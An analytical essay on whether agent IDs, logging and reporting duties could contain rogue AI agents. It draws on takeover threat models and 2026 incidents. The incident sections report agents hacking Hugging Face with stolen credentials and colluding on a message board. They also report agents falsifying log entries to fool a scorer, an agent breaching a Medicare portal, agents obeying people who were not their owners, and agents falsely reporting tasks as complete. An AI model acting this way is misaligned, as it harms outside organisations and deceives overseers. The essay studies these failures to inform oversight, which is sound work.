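Ball also considers attaching the identifier to a model or model family, so that enough crimes by some copies would put all self-sovereign copies on the blacklist. He hopes this would encourage the AI systems that will soon do most AI research to align their successors well. But the threat may do little to deter a single copy, because if a million copies share one record, each copy's behaviour hardly affects whether the family is blacklisted. Cowen and Pearson also note that people retrain models and merge them with others, so it may be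 hard to say which family an agent belongs to.

Ball says nobody is close to building such a system. He expects an effort led by the US government to fail, partly because Americans distrust federal identity schemes, and thinks a startup or a non-profit might have to build it with government as a partner. The system is meant to make lawful work a better option than crime for agents that could choose either, and he doesn't claim that it would stop every rogue agent.

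### Agents that are not yet good at hiding

The premise that the worst AI knows the rules and wants to escape them assumes a very capable system. Developers may well build less capable misaligned systems first, and some would try to escape the rules and do it badly. MIRI agrees that the first AI systems to plot against their evaluators are relatively bad at it. It cites Anthropic's 2024 *Sleeper Agents* experiment, in which a model with secret instructions reasoned incompetently about when to lie so that its developers would release it.

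Some early self-spreading agents may not control their own model. The discussion of *Personality Self-Replicators*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes agents that spread while sending their requests to a leading commercial model. They wouldn't need the skill to steal or run a model, but the company that hosts it could cut them off. It could also search its logs for them with the tracing method that Chocron and colleagues tested. The company would have less control over these agents as open models improve, because the agents could then run a model themselves.

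Logs and incident reports could therefore catch misaligned agents that are still clumsy, before competent ones arrive. Chan told Filan that he prefers tools that people can tighten as evidence accumulates. A basic ID might show only that an agent is acting, without naming its user. If agents kept finding ways round their limits, governments could require IDs that name an accountable person and list the agent's tools. On this view, building a light version early lets people respond to failures later.

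MIRI answers that observers who see an AI scheme clumsily tend to conclude that AI scheming is harmless, and that even if one company recognises the danger and stops, this doesn't stop a less careful rival. MIRI also warns that developers who reject models with visibly dangerous thoughts may end up with models that hide those thoughts. Similarly, a developer that trained its next model to avoid whatever appeared in incident reports might end up with an agent that causes fewer reports without being safer.

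The strength of this reply depends on how long misaligned agents stay clumsy and whether anyone acts during that time. If capabilities jump quickly, there may be very few early failures to learn from. If they improve over several years, agent infrastructure could supply much of the evidence that persuades governments to act, even though it could not contain the final system.

### Standing out for lack of an ID

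An agent may be able to avoid registering, but once most others have registered, its absence from the registry is some evidence that it is rogue. Suppose 100 of a million agents are rogue and never register. If 10 per cent of honest agents register, about 900,000 agents have no ID, and only one in 9,000 of those is rogue. If 99.9 per cent of honest agents register, only about 1,100 have no ID, and one in eleven is rogue. Investigators could look at all 1,100, which would be impractical with 900,000.

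Cowen and Pearson borrow a legal version of this from Shruti Rajagopalan of George Mason University, who compares an unregistered agent to a ship without a nationality. Under maritime law, she says, being stateless is enough to trigger enforcement. Any compliant provider could likewise refuse an unregistered agent without first showing that it had done anything wrong.

The signal works only if people can tell that an unregistered agent is an agent, which is why Fiske's warning about agents that pass as human matters. It also casts suspicion on the other thousand unregistered agents in the example, which belong to honest people, some of whom value their privacy. That suspicion is easier to justify when a purchase involves thousands of chips than when it involves a train ticket.

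An agent can avoid the signal altogether by using somebody else's identity. If the identity is stolen, its owner may notice unfamiliar activity, as Geoffrey Fowler did when a phone alert showed him the egg purchase. An owner who has sold the identity won't complain, though investigators would at least have a person to question. Neither the owner's complaint nor the investigation helps much if the agent needs the identity for only an hour. Registration is probably more useful against an agent that has to keep operating for months than against one that needs a single transaction.

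Broughel, in *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents*, argues that these gaps are familiar from banking. Banks must establish who their customers are, and some criminals still open accounts with false papers or shell companies, but nobody treats that as a reason to abandon the rules. He judges a regime by whether it improves behaviour at the margin. That test is sound for fraud but less convincing for a takeover, because society can survive thousands of failures of bank rules, whereas one successful takeover might be irreversible.

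Broughel also suggests a small fee on each agent transaction, which computing suppliers and payment firms would collect. He says spam exists because sending another email costs nothing, and that charging a penny per message would end it. The fee would do much more to deter harms that need many attempts than harms that need few. At a cent each, ten million attempts would cost $100,000, while the 100 attempts in the weakest-link example would cost $1.

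### Fines, blacklists and frozen money

Fines deter people because people want to keep their money and expect to be around to feel the loss. Cowen and Pearson doubt that either is reliably true of an agent. They call the gap between whatever made a decision and whatever bears the penalty "the incidence problem". A penalty can't deter the decision-maker if it doesn't reach it. The legal identity that a court can fine may not be the same thing as the mixture of weights, code and context that decided to break the law, and the agent may be able to abandon that identity easily.

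But blacklists and freezes can also disable an agent they don't deter. If the authorities freeze an agent's money and suppliers of computing refuse to serve it, the agent loses the ability to act, whether or not it cares about the penalty. For this reason, Qu and colleagues propose attaching legal duties to an agent's assets, so that a court could freeze or seize them, while people who helped to deploy the agent or profited from it would remain liable. It may well be true that penalties don't deter a misaligned agent, but the argument holds only if they can't disable it either. That depends on whether the agent has money and computing that the authorities can't reach.

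Some writers would offer such an agent benefits instead of threatening it. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests giving misaligned agents the autonomy they ask for, with the long-term aim of bringing them into the legal system with many of the rights of adults. It builds on Salib and Goldstein's argument that an AI with property and contracts has something to lose. The offer could be made to an agent that states its aims openly, but a scheming agent wouldn't ask, because asking would reveal that it is misaligned. A credible offer might still persuade some agents that honesty is the better choice.

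Cowen and Pearson also think penalties can help with agents that are only partly misaligned. An agent in a situation its training didn't cover may drift from what its developers wanted without any plan to resist them. A clear rule backed by a penalty gives it a reason to stay within bounds when its training no longer does. They expect this to work for accidents but much less well against deliberate resistance.

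### When the agent never leaves

The reply about money and computing has a serious gap, because it doesn't cover a model that stays inside an AI company. An escaped model has to buy its own chips, but one that stays runs on some of the best hardware in the world at the company's expense. It may also have access to the company's research, including the training of its successor. A scheming model might therefore have little reason to leave, and while it stays, IDs that shops and banks check do almost nothing to constrain it.

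Events in 2026 give this premise some support. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* notes that the incidents it lists, at both OpenAI and Anthropic, all happened during testing, before the systems reached customers. In each, though, the agents reached outsiders' computers, so public infrastructure might have helped at that point if the outsiders had been able to recognise the agents and had known whom to call.

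A developer can use credentials, logs and access limits inside its own company without waiting for anyone else, as it can with AI control. The weakest-link problem is then limited to gaps in that company's systems. Outsiders still can't see whether the developer has done this, though reports such as the model deployment cards could help.

MIRI wants governments to build an "off switch" for frontier AI rather than rely on companies to restrain themselves. Governments would identify the developers, track the relevant hardware and allow advanced AI work only in a limited number of monitored places. MIRI adds that the same systems could help with smaller emergencies, such as agents that get stuck in loops and flood the internet with traffic. MIRI gives one of the strongest warnings about AI takeover, and it too calls for outside identification and monitoring, though of chips and developers rather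 than agents.

Chan told Filan that if one party could unilaterally shut down any agent by its ID, a government might misuse that power, and it would be hard to take away. An off switch for computing centres carries the same risk, but it doesn't depend on agents having IDs. An agent that refuses to register still needs chips to run, and those chips have an owner and a physical location.

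## What the agent incidents of 2026 show

During 2026, AI agents got into several organisations' computers without permission, mostly while their developers were training or testing them. These cases are some of the best evidence available on whether agent infrastructure would help. Three facts about each case help show, at least roughly, whether an ID, a duty to keep or report logs, or an access rule would have changed the outcome: whether the affected organisation knew it was dealing with an agent and whose it was, who held the records, and how long attribution took.

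### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the test would measure the models' full ability, and it believes the agents were only trying to pass the test.

Hugging Face quickly worked out that an AI agent had attacked it, but not whose agent it was. In its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, the company said it didn't know whether the attacker had used a hosted model with its safeguards defeated or an open model that anybody can run, even though it had an unusually detailed log of the attacker's actions. It later explained that it had reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the agent's own logs on a code sandbox, an isolated computer for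 running programs.

OpenAI had the other half of the evidence. It later reported that a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack. Staff on duty linked the activity to the hacking test but advised that nobody needed to stop it. After another alert on 5 July, they found signs that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of an internal service, and took the service offline. The tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several such signs, and OpenAI accepts that some could have prompted an earlier response.

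On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its own data. Three days later, while following up a new alert, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials that the agents had collected. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them. It had also found the name of one of OpenAI's machines. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned from this exchange that it was responsible. Attribution took seven days from the end of the attack and depended on the two companies comparing their records.

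An agent ID would probably not have prevented the attack. OpenAI (2026) found that its agents had used four accounts on four outside services, with login details that the accounts' owners had accidentally exposed. A website that checked IDs might therefore have mistaken the agents for genuine customers. OpenAI also had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created on its own systems, so an ID service running there might have been compromised too. IDs could have made attribution faster. If OpenAI had published a list of its test machines and a contact number, Hugging Face might have contacted OpenAI as soon as the machine's name turned up. The tracing method that Chocron and colleagues tested would have worked only if OpenAI had searched its own test runs as well as its customers' sessions.

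More logging would not have helped much either, because OpenAI already had the logs and the alerts. It lacked a rule that such an alert stops the test until somebody senior has reviewed it. Applying that rule on 27 June or 5 July would probably have prevented the attack. OpenAI also claims that the guardrails in its commercial products would have detected the activity as unsafe. The company is judging its own product in hindsight, but the claim fits the argument for oversight layers.

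Hugging Face's investigators had a different identity problem. The commercial AI models they first used to analyse the attack log refused to process it, because the safeguards couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. The investigators switched to an open model on their own machines. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved security teams fuller access to its models. A credential proving that they were legitimate investigators could have saved time during the investigation.

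### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI then let three outsiders examine its records: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's premises. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of what the agents had read, written and done.

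They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had communicated on an improvised message board. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They gave themselves names, assigned each other work and developed rules for sharing equipment, though the rules sometimes broke down. Some agents risked failing their own exercises to gain information for the group. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

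Agents had falsified some entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, always on a small scale. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the test's automated scorer, not people. The agents made little effort to disguise that reasoning, which is why the investigators could learn so much about their motives. The falsified entries support Dai and colleagues' concern about logs that no independent record can confirm, since the agents themselves were altering the evidence.

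The investigators also depended on OpenAI for access. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That left out most of the earlier warnings and the company's response to them, which matter most for deciding whether better logs would have helped. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. METR has since called for independent investigations that would also establish whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months.

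### The Medicare portal

On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It opened non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Unlike Hugging Face, which noticed that something had attacked it, the Australian government didn't notice the breach. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if the company hadn't reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

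Documents that the government released on 23 November show where the time went. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the sequence:

| Date (2026) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 84 |
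| 11 September | The agency's staff read the email | 85 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 89 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office hears of it | 93 |

OpenAI found the breach only when it went back through billions of earlier training and test runs. It then waited at least 29 days before writing to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. That count may be off by a day because the dates after June are Australian. Kwon told the hearing that the company had wanted to understand the facts first but now thinks it better to share partial information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

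Agent IDs would have done little here, because a victim that doesn't know about a breach has nothing to attribute. A label on the agent's requests might have made the breach easier to spot, for example if someone had set the portal's software to raise an alarm whenever a declared agent opened anything except the published statistics. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the official investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

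A reporting duty would have removed only part of the delay. If the law had required OpenAI to notify a victim within three days of recording a breach, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, after 58 days instead of 84. The first 55 days would have remained, because no reporting duty can apply before the company knows what its agent has done. Shortening that part requires the developer to monitor its agents while they run. Kwon said OpenAI now does so during training. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this allowed the company to tell the state of New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours.

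The documents also suggest that a reporting duty shouldn't depend on the victim to make an incident public. Services Australia rated the breach as low in impact, and its head of cybersecurity wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publicise it without the other's consent. An agency may have good reasons to control when an embarrassing breach becomes public, but under such an agreement other organisations would learn nothing until both sides were ready. Reports to a regulator would avoid that problem. Australia is considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI says it would welcome, and the government plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

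### Tests that reached real systems

In July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three organisations during security tests. The company said a misunderstanding with its testing partner had left the models with internet access that Anthropic hadn't intended. According to its statement in The Nightly's *Anthropic’s Claude AI model hacked three companies during safety testing*, Claude treated the real systems it came across as part of the exercise. Anthropic considered the incidents less severe than the one at Hugging Face and said Claude had kept to its assigned task. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) dates the faulty tests back to April, so up to about four months may have passed before the disclosure.

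If Anthropic's account is right, authorisation is best suited to preventing this kind of failure, because the agents were mistaken about which systems they were allowed to attack. A delegation token listing the permitted targets, enforced by software outside the agent, would have kept them to those targets. Even a public notice that a system was real might have stopped a model that was trying to stay within the exercise. But a token has to be set up correctly, and the companies had already failed to put in place a stronger limit they intended, which was no internet access at all.

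The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem in its own tests. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge. Scientific American reports that most came from an agent built on Anthropic's Mythos 5, and a couple from one built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI said the activity was more severe than it had anticipated and showed signs of "novel, potentially deceptive behaviours". These signs matter to people who worry about scheming, but they are much weaker evidence than a hidden plan would be.

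AISI ran the agents itself, so it didn't have to trace anybody. It also hadn't built them, so its records didn't depend on a developer's willingness to report on its own product. A government can't run every agent, but for tests of dangerous abilities, having someone other than the developer keep a set of records seems a fairly cheap way to get evidence that outsiders can trust.

### What outsiders found without the developer

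In a few cases, outsiders noticed agents before the developer said anything. Reuters reported in September that thousands of agents, which it believed were OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers to a timed test. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how volunteers then found more sites where agents had gathered. OpenAI discussed the incident publicly only after the Reuters story. It said the industry had no clear standard for reporting unintended behaviour during training and testing, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

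Transluce, an independent research lab, had similar success with US government websites, finding data on the open web that revealed new details of what some agents had done there. It took these details to OpenAI. According to Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, OpenAI then disclosed that its agents had used two Securities and Exchange Commission websites and census data in unexpected ways. OpenAI found no access to accounts or non-public information. Transluce also reported that agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. The department found no sign of any effect.

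Some of the activity Transluce found, which targeted the Justice and Commerce departments and websites in several states, was "not clearly attributable to OpenAI". A signed label on each request would have been most useful here. Much of the activity involved public pages and no attempt at secrecy, and the websites' owners mainly needed to know whom to contact. A developer could voluntarily label all its ordinary test traffic. But traffic from agents that had got round the company's network controls might not carry a label, so the labels could miss the most serious cases.

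### Agents that obeyed the wrong person

In the incidents described so far, an organisation needed to know more about an agent, but an agent may also need to know more about the person giving it instructions. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents in February 2026 and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them over two weeks. Each agent had an owner, an email account and access to a chat server where other people could write to it. The paper documents eleven cases. Among other failures, agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information and were vulnerable to impersonation. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise.

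In one case, a researcher gave an agent called Ash a made-up password and asked it to keep the password secret. She wasn't Ash's owner. When Ash revealed that a secret existed, she asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting a single message, so it eventually suggested resetting its whole email account. She confirmed when Ash asked, and the reset cut it off from its mail. Asking for confirmation is a standard safeguard, but it was useless here because she had no authority over the account.

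An ID for Ash wouldn't have helped, since everybody knew which agent it was. Ash needed proof of who was speaking and what that person was allowed to request. Shapira and colleagues warn against confusing "displayed identity" with "verified authority". If the email software had required the owner's signature before a reset, Ash's mistake would have done no damage. A rule in Ash's instructions would have been a much weaker safeguard, because these agents could rewrite their instructions.

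The study shows that such failures happen, but not how often, because the researchers were trying to cause them and the agents had far more access than is sensible. The makers of OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents, advise against letting untrusted people write to the agents. Newer models may also be better at recognising their owners. Still, agents that deal with strangers will routinely meet people who claim more authority than they have, so these failures are a strong practical argument for delegation that software can check.

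### What each side can claim

The table compares the incidents that reached outside organisations. The last column is a judgement, and in most cases nobody has tested it.

| Case | Did the affected party know? | Who held the records? | How long did attribution take? | What might have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | It knew an agent had attacked, but not whose | Both companies, each with part | 7 days after the attack ended | An ID might have saved days; stopping the tests after the early alerts would probably have prevented the attack |
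| Medicare portal | No | OpenAI | Up to 55 days for OpenAI; 84 for the government | A reporting duty could have saved about 26 days, and live monitoring much of the rest |
| Anthropic's tests | Unclear | Anthropic, and presumably its testing partner | Up to about four months | A limit on permitted targets, enforced outside the agent |
| AISI's tests | Unclear | AISI | No tracing needed | Stricter control of internet access |
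| US government websites | Unclear | OpenAI, with some traces on the open web | Some activity was still unattributed in late September | Signed labels on test traffic |

Supporters of infrastructure can fairly claim that attribution was slow and depended on the developer. OpenAI's records were needed to identify the Hugging Face attacker, and Services Australia learned of its breach only because OpenAI chose to notify it. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents and was spending over $500,000 a day on computing to search about 50 petabytes of records for more incidents. If every outgoing request had carried an identifier for the run that sent it, a simple lookup might have replaced much of that search.

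They can also point to the message board as strong evidence of multi-agent risk. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on it during the main attack quickly joined in. The agents wrote that the activity was out of scope and unethical, but took part because it would help the group. A test of one isolated agent would have missed this. However, all these agents came from OpenAI, which had trained one of the two models specifically to persist and to collaborate. OpenAI could change its training and its test environment without any protocol between companies.

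Sceptics have good evidence for their claim that an agent acting outside its authority doesn't identify itself. None of the agents in these cases is known to have presented a credential showing whose it was, and those at Hugging Face used other people's accounts. They did this without any apparent plan to seize power or deceive the public, and an agent with such a plan would presumably take more care. The cases also fit the sceptics' premise that the decisive events happen inside the developer, since the best chance to prevent the Hugging Face attack came when OpenAI staff looked at the alerts.

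Neither side's argument accounts for all the evidence. The agents that worried people most left thousands of log entries, which researchers from METR and Redwood used to understand what had happened. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one. If that is right, records of how misaligned agents behave while they are still careless are very valuable, and people may not have long to collect them.

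The 2026 cases provide the strongest evidence for monitoring inside AI companies, outside access to their logs and a duty to report incidents quickly. The evidence is much weaker for IDs that shops, banks and websites check, whose main benefit would have been helping victims learn sooner whom to call. Ball, in Hyperdimensional, nevertheless thinks that governing AI may depend on something like his identifier system, because he expects future groups of agents to combine models from several companies and run on dozens of cloud providers. No single developer would then hold the kind of records used to solve the 2026 cases.

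A criminal who runs an open model on his own machines already leaves no such records. If he had broken into the Medicare portal, no email would have arrived on 10 September.

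## Whether this work belongs on a safety researcher's agenda

An earlier warning about the Medicare breach would have helped Services Australia, but building a better warning system may still be a poor use of a safety researcher's year. A lawyer, a standards engineer or an OpenAI employee might do it better than someone trained to study how models deceive people, and might do it without being asked.

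The value of a year that a researcher spends working on a tool is roughly the harm the finished tool would prevent, multiplied by how much her year raises the chance that somebody finishes it. As an invented example, suppose a common login standard for agents would prevent 10 units of harm, and her work would raise the chance of one being produced from 95 to 96 per cent. Her year would be worth 0.1 units. A system for tracing agents across companies would prevent only 4 units, but her work would raise the chance of it being built from 10 to 15 per cent. A year on tracing would therefore be worth 0.2 units, which makes it the better project even though the finished tool would prevent less harm.

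### Criteria for choosing a problem

People who compare research topics usually start with the size of the risk, the chance that the work succeeds and how many others are already doing it. Some also ask whether the work would help against several dangers at once and whether they have the right skills.

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), Andrew Critch scored ten areas of AI research out of 10 for how much they helped to prevent an existential catastrophe, how much a researcher could learn from them and how neglected they were. He called the scores entirely subjective. Accountability, meaning work that makes it easier to hold people and institutions responsible for what AI systems do, scored 8 for helpfulness, and only interpretability scored as high. He expected accountability's score for neglect to fall from 7 to 5 by 2030, and interpretability's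 from 6 to 2.

Critch was thinking mainly of AI companies. He pointed out that a drug company needs certification to develop a synthetic virus, has to follow set safety procedures and must let outsiders audit it, whereas a technology company could develop dangerous AI in private under its own rules. This comparison supports outside access to a developer's logs much more directly than it supports IDs for shopping agents. He rated training several agents to deal with one another only 2 for helpfulness, because companies would mostly use the results to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines, which might learn to cooperate at people's expense. Designing protocols between agents might therefore be work he rated highly or poorly, depending on whether the protocol makes agents more accountable or just more capable.

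Alan Chan suggested a different starting point to Filan, which was to look for easy wins. Most people already agree that users should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and the EU's AI Act contains a rule to that effect, so he thought a basic ID could build on existing law. But he also asked of such a win, "is it actually a useful thing to do?"

Chan's preference for measures that help against many threats is sensible under uncertainty, but it appeals less to someone who is fairly sure which threat matters most. For a researcher who attributes 90 per cent of the expected harm from AI to takeover, a tool that cut the risk of takeover by an eighth would be more valuable than one that eliminated every other harm.

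### What companies will build without help

The case for safety researchers working on agent infrastructure looks weakest on neglect, because companies have their own reasons to build it. Chan told alignment researchers that he expected many websites to want agent IDs to discourage scams and other illicit activity. Casper and Mindermann (2026) write in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that worries about reliability and security are leading bottlenecks to the adoption of agents, so progress is "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard". Google, Visa, Mastercard and Cloudflare are already working on payments and access for agents. Critch had made the same point about the robustness of AI systems to changing conditions. He gave that topic a neglect score of only 3, falling to 1 by 2030, because companies can't sell products without it.

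But this argument applies to only part of the field. A company has a good reason to build something when it gets most of the benefit. The table applies that test to six kinds of work, and its last column is a judgement.

| Work | Who benefits | Who bears the cost | Will companies do it unprompted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login and delegation for agents | Agent companies and the services they use | The same companies | Yes |
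| Payment records and spending limits | Banks, card networks and shops | The same companies | Yes |
| Blocking unwanted agents | The website that blocks them | The same website | Yes |
| Tracing an agent from a victim's records to a vendor's | The victim | The vendor, which searches its logs and may lose a customer | Probably only under pressure |
| Closing an agent channel during an outbreak | Everybody the outbreak would have reached | The service that loses the traffic | Too late, if the service waits until it suffers itself |
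| Measuring how much influence people are losing | The public | Whoever collects the data | Hardly at all |

Some independent evidence suggests that companies undersupply shared tools. *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, by the AI security firm Irregular, names shared resources, assessment protocols and incident response practices as the most cost-effective work in its field, and adds that the field lacks common tools of this kind. The most important priorities tend to need partnerships with governments or deep technical research, and no single actor can take them all on.

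Much of the money for the neglected parts seems to come from governments and philanthropists. Australia's industry department paid for the framework by Reid and colleagues on failures that cross organisations. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, hosts *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (2025), which calls it essential to prioritise the security of agent systems. It also paid for the August 2026 workshop on agent identity. These grants show that some funders doubt the market will fund this work. They also make the work slightly less neglected, though none shows how much money is involved.

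A commercial version may also omit the feature that matters for safety. Signed web requests, for example, don't identify a person or company that can be held liable. A safety researcher could improve such a standard without writing it, by spending a few months in the group that drafts it and arguing for an optional field that names a responsible party.

Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't be enough unless developers also have stronger incentives and face more accountability. If so, the problem may not be a lack of research. The Hugging Face attack supports their view, since OpenAI already had the alerts but needed a rule for acting on them.

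Critch's 2020 essay gives the best reply. He argues that governments rarely demand what companies can plausibly call impossible. Companies can dismiss a legal requirement if the technique it calls for is ten years of research away, but this is harder once somebody has published a working version. He thought publishing such techniques was the most important thing a computer scientist could do for existential safety. The tracing method that Chocron and colleagues tested is an example, because it makes it harder for vendors to claim that nobody could search their logs for a planted code.

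### The Critch and Christiano exchange

The argument that companies will do the work anyway can also count against alignment research, and Critch used it that way in 2021. His post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, written with help from Thomas Krendl Gilbert, gives several versions of the "production web" story, in which automated companies end up trading mostly with one another. A robust agent-agnostic process continues no matter who carries out each step. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and she soon catches up, so it can be easier to change the whole group's mind than hers.

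In his stories, the process is competitive pressure. Companies automate their managers first in one version and their engineers first in another, and both end with human extinction. In a third version, which bears directly on agent infrastructure, governments demand regular, detailed reports on what the automated companies spend and how this benefits society. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. The stricter countries relax theirs too or become less significant, and the reports don't change the outcome.

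Critch thought that aligning the agents and reducing the pressure on them were complementary and arguably both necessary. But he thought an additional researcher would do more good working on how AI-run companies and countries could bargain with one another, because the largest technology companies were already trying hard to make their systems do what they wanted. He said he would change his mind if those companies stopped trying.

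Alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected in a comment under the post that the stories didn't make sense if the AI systems were aligned. He asked why a company whose systems were loyal to its shareholders would produce things for the sake of production. Critch described a board that meets often with its automated chief executive to correct its decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without them, even though the system warns that its decisions will then drift away from what the board wants. Every board wishes the others would stop giving up these meetings, but none of them can arrange it.

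Christiano considered a system that keeps its owner satisfied while drifting from what the owner really wants a central example of misalignment, and so of what alignment research exists to prevent. He and Critch disagreed partly about what "alignment" means. Critch treated it as a matter of degree, and pointed out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is almost zero. Many nearly aligned decisions could therefore add up to a disaster.

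They also disagreed about how much of a competitive disadvantage it would be to keep human values. Christiano compared somebody who reinvests 95 per cent of their income with a world that reinvests 99 per cent on average. He estimated that this person's share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. With simple compounding, the fall is closer to a third, which strengthens his argument. Critch replied that the disadvantage would be larger early on, when a country that automated faster could threaten its rivals and force them to copy it.

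Christiano concluded that aligning one system with one person was the easiest way to make progress, and he was sceptical of most of the coordination research that Critch recommended. Another commenter argued that aligned systems could design ways to cooperate by themselves. Critch had already rejected this argument in 2020 because he thought that leaving such questions to future AI would make people less able to judge whether its answers were reasonable.

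Events since then count somewhat against Critch's claim that companies' own incentives will lead them to solve alignment. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to stop its agents from attacking another company in July 2026, and it failed. But Christiano's position also depends on aligned systems being able to solve the problems between institutions, and the 2026 incidents don't test that because the agents involved weren't reliably aligned.

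### Where named researchers stand

Chan, who sees infrastructure as a backup to alignment, comes closest to treating the two as complementary. In his talk, he openly tried to recruit some alignment researchers, though he never suggested that alignment researchers in general should switch.

David Krueger's career supports the idea that researchers' fears determine their topics. He co-wrote *IDs for AI Systems* with Chan and the gradual disempowerment paper with Kulveit. He also wrote a report with Critch that relates 29 research directions to existential risk (CHAI, *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish “AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)”*, 2020). But the proposals in the disempowerment paper don't mention IDs, so his work on both papers shows only that an interest in IDs is compatible with a concern about disempowerment.

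Dan Hendrycks fits that idea less well. In 2023, his Center for AI Safety published the one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In 2026, it hosted the workshop on agent infrastructure with Gillian Hadfield. In the article that followed, Hadfield and colleagues called their proposals "crucial and tractable" and put agent infrastructure at the centre of AI governance.

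Some of those proposals respond to the danger that sceptics say infrastructure can't address. Hadfield and colleagues warn that the next attack like the one on Hugging Face could come from AI systems with no human principal, running on poorly monitored computers. Someone who fears AI takeover and believes that a rogue agent would need money can therefore support their proposed limits on payments.

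David Duvenaud, another co-author of the gradual disempowerment paper, has also helped design tests of whether models could sabotage the people overseeing them. Asked to compare gradual disempowerment with a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to rebel, he wrote that work on the second is still underfunded. He called gradual disempowerment "much less shovel-ready as a discipline", presumably meaning that newcomers can find well-defined experiments on deception more easily than on society's slow decline. He didn't think it was very important to decide which mattered more, partly because the two kinds of work may need different skills.

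Duvenaud also offers evidence that the subject is neglected. For two years he asked people at the major AI companies, including founders, what a good future with human-level AI would look like. He found almost nobody whose plan went much further than solving alignment and avoiding an arms race. There seems to be room for new work, but the subject may be neglected because nobody knows how to make progress on it.

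### Threat models, speed and training

Threat models don't fully explain the disagreement. If they did, people who fear takeover would avoid infrastructure work and people who fear slow disempowerment would do it. Krueger roughly fits this pattern, but Hendrycks and Ryan Greenblatt don't. Greenblatt took disempowerment seriously enough to propose a remedy, but he chose loyal AI representatives over registries and logs. These are a few prominent people who chose to write about their views, so their examples don't show how common the pattern is.

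Critch and Christiano are a better test because they argued about the same scenario. Their estimates of the danger may well have differed. Critch gave at least a 10 per cent chance this century to a race between cultures that ended in human extinction, and at most about 3 per cent to a takeover by a single system. But Christiano wrote a story in which people's oversight of AI works for a while and then fails catastrophically. Both could imagine institutions gradually losing control. They disagreed about the remedy, whether to work on the systems or on the relations between them, and a threat model doesn't settle that question.

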